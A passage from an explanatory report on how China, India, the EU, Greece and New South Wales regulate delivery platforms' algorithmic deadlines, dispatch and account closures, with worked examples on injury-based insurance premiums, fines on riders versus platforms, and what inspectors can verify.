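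Tracking may also discourage riders from using the timer. If riders believe that violations are easier to detect when navigation is open, those who run the most red lights have a reason to keep it closed. The platform would then collect its best data on careful riders, and the timer would not reach the riders whose behaviour most needs to change.

All these scores rate the rider, although the platform sets the deadline, the number of orders and the route. The platform could use the same data to rate its own decisions. It could count injuries per million orders under each deadline rule and change the rules with the highest injury rates. Riders would have no reason to hide accidents if the count never affected their own orders.

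## What regulators have required

Governments first tried to make delivery safer by punishing riders. In 2017, Shenzhen announced a one-year ban from the industry for any rider police caught breaking traffic laws three times, and Shanghai made riders pass an exam on traffic rules, according to Sixth Tone's *Nanjing Police Curb Food Couriers’ Risky Driving*. Neither measure changed delivery deadlines. Since 2021, regulators have also tried to change what the software optimizes, how companies use it to make decisions about workers, and who pays when a rider gets hurt.

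### China's rules on deadlines and dispatch

In July 2021, less than a year after the *Renwu* investigation, seven Chinese agencies issued a guideline on the treatment of delivery riders. *Connecting some of the dots before Meituan sheds $60 bln in valuation*, from the Chinese policy newsletter Pekingnology, includes a translation. Under the guideline, platforms may not use the "most stringent algorithm" to assess riders, and should "appropriately relax" their deadlines. They should set requirements for order numbers, punctuality and time online by a method the agencies called 算法取中, roughly "taking the middle".

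None of these phrases comes with a number, and "taking the middle" could result in strict deadlines. If a platform used the median of recent delivery times as its deadline, half of all deliveries would be late. Speeding by riders would also lower the median. Pekingnology interprets the phrase more generously, as people stepping in to choose a more humane setting than the software would produce by itself.

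The guideline also calls for the software to give a fatigue warning and send no orders for 20 minutes when a rider has delivered continuously for more than four hours. A rider doing normal work should earn at least the local minimum wage. Platforms should announce changes to assessments and penalties in advance and listen to riders and unions.

A guideline of this kind tells officials and companies what to do but sets no fines. Investors still took it seriously, and Meituan lost about $60 billion in market value in two days, although China was also tightening control of technology companies generally. More than a dozen riders told Seow and Zhang (2021), reporters for the news agency AFP, that little had changed. One, Zhuang Zhenhua, delivered a meal exactly on time, but a glitch recorded it as late and he lost half of his earnings.

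The cyberspace regulator's binding rules on recommendation algorithms have been in force since March 2022. Platforms that dispatch workers must protect those workers' pay and rest, and must improve the algorithms that assign orders and determine pay, working hours, rewards and penalties. But the rules set no minimum delivery time, so inspectors have no figure to check a deadline against.

From November 2024 to February 2025, the same regulator ran a campaign against harmful algorithms. It warned platforms not to cut delivery times so far that late deliveries, traffic violations and accidents increased. This was a better test than the 2021 wording, because officials can count accidents. According to Xinhua, the regulator later said that platforms had reduced or removed late penalties and begun showing customers a time window instead of a single arrival time. Xinhua's account doesn't include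 figures for violations or accidents, so it doesn't show whether the companies met the test.

### A speed limit for the calculation

In September 2025, China's market regulator published a draft standard for delivery platforms. Much of it concerned the fees restaurants pay, but it also called for platforms to limit riders' working time and warn them after four hours of continuous orders, according to Fan (2025), in *Food delivery platforms set for healthier growth*. The final version, published in December, calls for compulsory rest as well as warnings and tells platforms not to use algorithms or bonuses to force riders into overtime, as 赵 (2025) reported for Xinhua. Dispatch must also account for road conditions and weather.

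Under the final standard, platforms should calculate delivery times using an average e-bike speed of no more than 15 km/h, according to 上海市市场监督管理局's *对市十六届人大四次会议第0958号代表建议的答复* (2026), a reply from Shanghai's market regulator to a local legislator. This cap would stop the feedback loop from shortening the riding part of the deadline, but the loop could still shorten the time allowed for lifts or waiting.

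But the standard is only recommended. *New rules for food delivery sector* (Cheng, 2025) reports that Meituan, JD.com and Taobao said they would adopt it voluntarily. The Shanghai regulator told the legislator that no national or local law or regulation sets a specific delivery time.

In 2023 an association of online retailers issued a local norm for Shanghai, with guidance from the city's commerce department and traffic police. It sets a minimum of 30 minutes for deliveries of up to 3 kilometres and 45 minutes for 3 to 5 kilometres. These minimums would have prevented some of the deadlines that riders described to *Renwu*. One rider had 20 minutes for a 1-kilometre order, including the wait for the food, and would now get at least 30. But the norm would have allowed the 2018 cut to 38 minutes for 3 kilometres, as well as the 30 minutes that Zhu Dahe got for 2 kilometres in 2019, which is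 exactly the minimum.

The 2021 guideline asked for a 20-minute break after four hours of continuous deliveries. Shanghai's market regulator, 上海市市场监督管理局, told the city's political advisers in *对市政协十四届二次会议第0179号提案的答复* (2024) that the main platforms all gave riders this break. In 2026, the same regulator described Taobao as sending a reminder after four hours and forcing a 20-minute break only after 11 hours. Either Taobao had relaxed the rule or the regulator's earlier description was too generous.

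Shanghai's agencies press the platforms mainly through meetings. In 2025, several agencies jointly told the three big platforms to adjust their delivery times to the new standard, according to the city's market regulator (上海市市场监督管理局). The police have been developing electronic tags that can identify an e-bike without an officer present. As a result, riders who run red lights may face more automatic enforcement than companies whose deadlines encourage them to do so.

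Meetings can still have an effect in China, where agencies have a lot of informal power over companies. The market regulator summoned the three platforms over their discounts in July 2025, and within weeks they promised to limit the discounts, although the price war continued into 2026. A rider named Li told China Daily that he used to get up to 12 orders at a time and now gets no more than six or seven, with more reasonable deadlines. This is one rider's account in a state newspaper, which credits the government, among others, with the change.

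Guidelines that the government published in April 2026 give workers more of a role. According to Xinhua, platforms must hear the views of unions and worker representatives when they change the rules for assigning orders, setting prices or estimating delivery times. An inspector can easily check whether a company held a meeting, but the company may not change its plans as a result.

### India's ten-minute promise

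In India, Blinkit and its rivals advertised grocery delivery in 10 minutes. After riders went on strike in late December 2025, the labour minister, Mansukh Mandaviya, urged the companies to stop promising a fixed delivery time. Blinkit dropped the 10-minute claim from its slogan in January 2026.

The request concerned advertising, so the companies could go on delivering as fast as before. Deepinder Goyal, the founder of Blinkit's parent company, had argued earlier that month that the speed came from having warehouses close to customers. He said staff packed an order within two and a half minutes, and the rider covered just under 2 kilometres in about eight minutes. That is an average of about 15 km/h, the same speed as in the Chinese standard.

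If these figures are right, a typical 10-minute delivery doesn't require speeding, but some trips are longer than average. A rider with 3 kilometres to cover in the same eight minutes would have to average 22.5 km/h, including stops at traffic lights.

Dropping the slogan may help riders a little, since a customer who expects groceries in 10 minutes may complain after 12. To find out whether riding has changed, the ministry would need to compare riding times for trips of the same length before and after January.

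### Europe's Platform Work Directive

About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, mainly regulates how companies use software to make decisions. It leaves them free to choose what the software optimizes, within limits. Member states must write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026.

Under Article 9, platforms must tell workers which main parameters their automated systems use and how much each one counts. They must also give this information before making changes that affect working conditions. This is difficult for a dispatch system like Meituan's, which recalculates its weights every 30 seconds. For example, lateness might count for more than distance at noon but less at 3 p.m. A useful disclosure would give the range of each weight and the targets that change it.

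Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* suggests that companies rate the importance of each input as high, medium or low, or give its exact weight. If a model is too complicated for that, the company could publish examples of similar inputs that led to different results. A rider could then see, for instance, that refusing one order had no effect on the next offer but refusing three did.

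Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation and a written reply within two weeks when they challenge a decision. If the decision violated their rights, the company must correct it and take steps to avoid similar decisions, including changing the software or no longer using it if appropriate. Ordinary appeals in the app usually don't include steps to avoid similar decisions.

Under Article 10, only a human may suspend or close an account. The people who oversee the system must have the training and authority to overrule it, and the company may not punish them for doing so. The company must also evaluate the effects of its automated decisions at least every two years, with worker representatives taking part.

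Article 12, the provision most relevant to deadlines, requires companies to assess whether their systems create a risk of accidents. It also bars them from using those systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers or endangers their health. A deadline that a rider can meet only by speeding seems a clear violation. It is less clear whether the ban covers a deadline that leaves a rider who obeys traffic laws 30 seconds to spare, or a bonus for finishing 20 orders by two o'clock.

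Article 21 allows courts to order a company to hand over evidence, including confidential information. A court with this power could demand the kind of evidence about the Frank ranking that Deliveroo didn't offer in Bologna.

The ban on undue pressure protects only "platform workers", meaning people with an employment relationship, but the rights to information and human review also cover the self-employed. Many riders therefore have to show that they are employees before the safety rules apply to them. The directive makes this easier by presuming employment when a platform directs and controls the work, unless the company proves otherwise. Each country decides which signs of control are enough.

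The Australian state of New South Wales has amended its work safety law, which already protected contractors as well as employees, to cover "digital work systems". Businesses must make sure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that the way their software allocates work doesn't endanger workers' health. They must consider risks such as excessive workloads and unreasonable performance targets. Union officials who suspect a violation can inspect the system, so enforcement doesn't depend entirely on government inspectors.

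### Late governments and a disputed bill

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had implemented the directive by the deadline (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it. Unions warned that some other countries planned to use the occasion to weaken existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*).

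Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) of Human Rights Watch write in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that the EU can take governments to court for implementing directives late, and that its Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delaying one on whistleblowers. They add that riders face penalties for late deliveries.

Greece's parliament was due to vote on its bill on 1 December. The bill gives workers information about the algorithms and requires a human to take part in closing an account. It also requires companies to address the risks of pressure to deliver faster and to report average hours and income to a government register (Καραγεώργου, 2026). *Delivery*, the source for these details, says workers can ask for a review when a decision was purely automated. The directive also covers decisions that software only supports. If the Greek law keeps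 the narrower wording, a company might avoid a review by having an employee approve each decision.

Fourteen Greek unions had sent the labour ministry a joint memorandum in October (Simits, 2026, *Delivery workers demand stronger protections as Greece prepares to adopt EU platform*). They complained that the published bill included none of their proposals. They also objected that it left freelancers without cover for accidents at work, forced riders to go to court to prove that they were employees, and protected the contractors who supply riders to the platforms (Ψαράκη, 2026, *Delivery*). The objection about freelancers is the most important for safety, because it concerns who pays for injuries.

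Subcontracting is also a problem in Germany, which had not published a draft law by the start of December. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support a proposal to make food-delivery platforms employ their riders directly. Without this requirement, a rider may have an employment contract with a small subcontractor while the platform's software controls how the rider works. Chinese station riders are in a similar position when an agency runs their depot.

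### Fines under data protection law

European regulators have already fined platforms under an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts important decisions made entirely by computer. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for closing drivers' accounts automatically, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). CNIL, the French regulator, had passed on a complaint from more than 170 drivers. Uber's software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and suspended or permanently removed those with low ratings, without human involvement.

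Uber will appeal the fine, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. It had already been fined €10 million and €290 million in cases that grew out of the same complaint. The three fines total more than €1.1 billion, but the drivers complained in 2020, and one who lost an account that year would have waited six years for the latest decision.

In 2021, Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, which runs the delivery app Glovo in Italy, €2.6 million and Deliveroo €2.5 million. It found that the companies had not properly explained to riders how their systems worked, and it ordered Foodinho to give riders a way to contest automated decisions. In 2024 it fined Foodinho another €5 million, partly for unlawful automated decisions and for collecting riders' locations when they weren't working. The second fine suggests that the first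 was not enough to make the company comply.

These cases show that regulators can prove violations of rules about data and decisions. They did not have to establish whether riders had enough time to stop at red lights, and they issued no fines for deadlines that were too short.

### Charging for injuries

By the end of July 2026, 34.59 million people had enrolled in China's injury insurance scheme and 25 platforms were taking part, Xinhua reported. Enrollment was more than three times the number of delivery riders, partly because the scheme also covers work such as ride-hailing and local freight.

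Only a premium that rises with injuries would give platforms a reason to lengthen deadlines. Suppose two platforms each deliver 100 million orders, and riders have 500 injuries on the first and 1,000 on the second, which sets tighter deadlines. If each injury costs the insurance scheme 30,000 yuan, the scheme pays 15 million yuan for the first platform and 30 million for the second.

| | First platform | Second platform |
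|---|---|---|
| Injury costs | 15 million yuan | 30 million yuan |
| Flat premium per order | 0.225 yuan | 0.225 yuan |
| Premium based on own injuries | 0.15 yuan | 0.30 yuan |

Under the flat premium, the first platform pays for part of the second platform's injuries. If premiums were based on each platform's own record, the second would save 0.15 yuan per order by matching the first's safety record. If its tighter deadlines bring in less extra business than that, it has a reason to lengthen them.

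A premium based on injuries would also give platforms a reason to discourage claims. The insurer could detect this by comparing claims with hospital and police records. A scheme that insures the rider doesn't charge the platform for an injured pedestrian.

### Fining the platform or the rider

Zhang and colleagues used game theory to compare a fine on the rider with a fine on the platform. In their model, the government first sets the fine for each when a delivery leads to an incident. The platform then sets the customer's delivery fee and the rider's pay. Finally, the rider decides whether to take the order and how fast to go. Customers order only if the meal is worth the fee and the wait.

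In the main version, the chance of an incident is

1 − t / T

where t is the time the ride takes and T is the time it would take at a safe speed. A rider who takes 8 minutes for a ride that safely takes 12 has a one-in-three chance of an incident.

A fine on riders can make riding more dangerous, as an example with invented numbers shows. The safe time is 12 minutes. The customer values the delivery at 14 yuan, less 1 yuan for each minute of waiting, so at a fee of 6 yuan the customer will wait at most 8 minutes. The rider gets half the fee, and the platform earns another yuan from the restaurant. Orders that end in an incident earn nothing. Riders refuse work that pays less than 10 yuan an hour on average.

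| | No penalty | Penalty on rider | Penalty on platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery fee | 6 yuan | 8 yuan | 4 yuan |
| Rider's pay per order | 3 yuan | 4 yuan | 2 yuan |
| Riding time | 8 min | 6 min | 10 min |
| Chance of an incident | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| Rider's hourly earnings, after penalties | 15 yuan | 10 yuan | 10 yuan |

The penalty here lowers a rider's expected hourly earnings by 20 yuan times the chance of an incident. At the old rate of 3 yuan an order, riders would expect only 8.33 yuan an hour and refuse the work, so the platform raises their pay to 4 yuan an order and the customer's fee to 8 yuan. A customer who pays 8 yuan will wait only 6 minutes, so the platform promises faster delivery and the rider has to go faster. A penalty half as large would change nothing, because riders would still accept the old rate.

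When the platform is penalized 2 yuan per incident, it profits most by setting a lower fee and a longer promised time. The rider then slows down but also earns less. In the paper's main model, too, a higher penalty on the platform never raises riders' hourly earnings and sometimes lowers them, so a government that used such a penalty might also need to set a pay floor.

The result depends on what makes riders hurry. Zhang and colleagues assume that penalties for lateness are severe enough that riders never exceed the promised time. In their main model, riders also gain nothing by going faster than the platform requires. But in the sensor study in Kaohsiung, riders sped up after bonus offers, which suggests that some hurry to earn more.

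Zhang and colleagues report an exception in a footnote to their online appendix. In one variation, speeding raises the chance of an incident only slightly, so riders have a strong reason of their own to speed. The best policy then includes fining riders. Real crashes are rare compared with the number of orders, so the exception may matter more than its place in a footnote suggests. A delivery that takes 10 minutes instead of 12 doesn't carry a 17% risk of a crash, although traffic violations are much more common.

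Even the best penalty may leave a lot of danger. In a version of the model that uses data from a Chinese platform and lets the platform set the fee and the rider's pay separately, the share of deliveries with some risk of an incident falls from about 90% to a little over 80% as society puts more value on avoiding incidents. A higher penalty would reduce risk further, but the platform would stop serving some customers, which counts as a loss in the model.

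Zhang, Tang and colleagues wrote in their 2022 working paper, *Reducing Traffic Incidents in Meal Delivery*, that the local government had considered their results and then begun drafting rules to hold platforms accountable.

### What an inspector can check

These rules differ a great deal in how easily a regulator can catch a company that breaks them.

| Rule | Evidence of a violation | How a company could evade its purpose |
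|---|---|---|
| At least 30 minutes for up to 3 km | A screenshot | Give the rider more orders at once |
| Dispatch must consider the weather | Access to the software, or many trip records | Give weather a tiny weight |
| A human must decide to close an account | Records of each decision | Approve whatever the software suggests |
| No undue pressure | Data on deadlines, speeds and injuries, plus a judgement | Argue about the meaning of "undue" |
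| Payment for each injury | Claims, checked against hospital records | Discourage claims |

The 30-minute minimum is the easiest rule to enforce, because any rider with a phone can report a violation. It is also crude, since 30 minutes may be generous for a snack from the shop next door but dangerously short for a hotpot that takes 25 minutes to cook. A ban on undue pressure could deal with both cases, but the regulator would have to understand the software well enough to argue with its developers. The directive requires governments to provide their authorities with that expertise.

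A regulator can also test whether human reviewers really examine account closures by checking how long they spend on each one and how often workers win on appeal. A reviewer who approves 400 closures in an eight-hour day spends an average of 72 seconds on each. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said they were later cleared. If a company's reviewers approve almost every closure but workers win half their appeals, the reviewers are probably catching few mistakes.

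To check compliance with rules about the algorithm's objective, an inspector could ask the platform to rerun old orders through its software. If the deadlines for 1,000 dry-weather orders hardly change when the weather is switched to heavy rain, the software gives rain little weight, whatever the company has disclosed. The inspector could also remove every trip faster than the legal speed limit from the training data and measure how much longer the deadlines become. The company wouldn't have to publish its code, but the regulator would need the legal power to demand these tests and someone who can tell whether the company ran them honestly.
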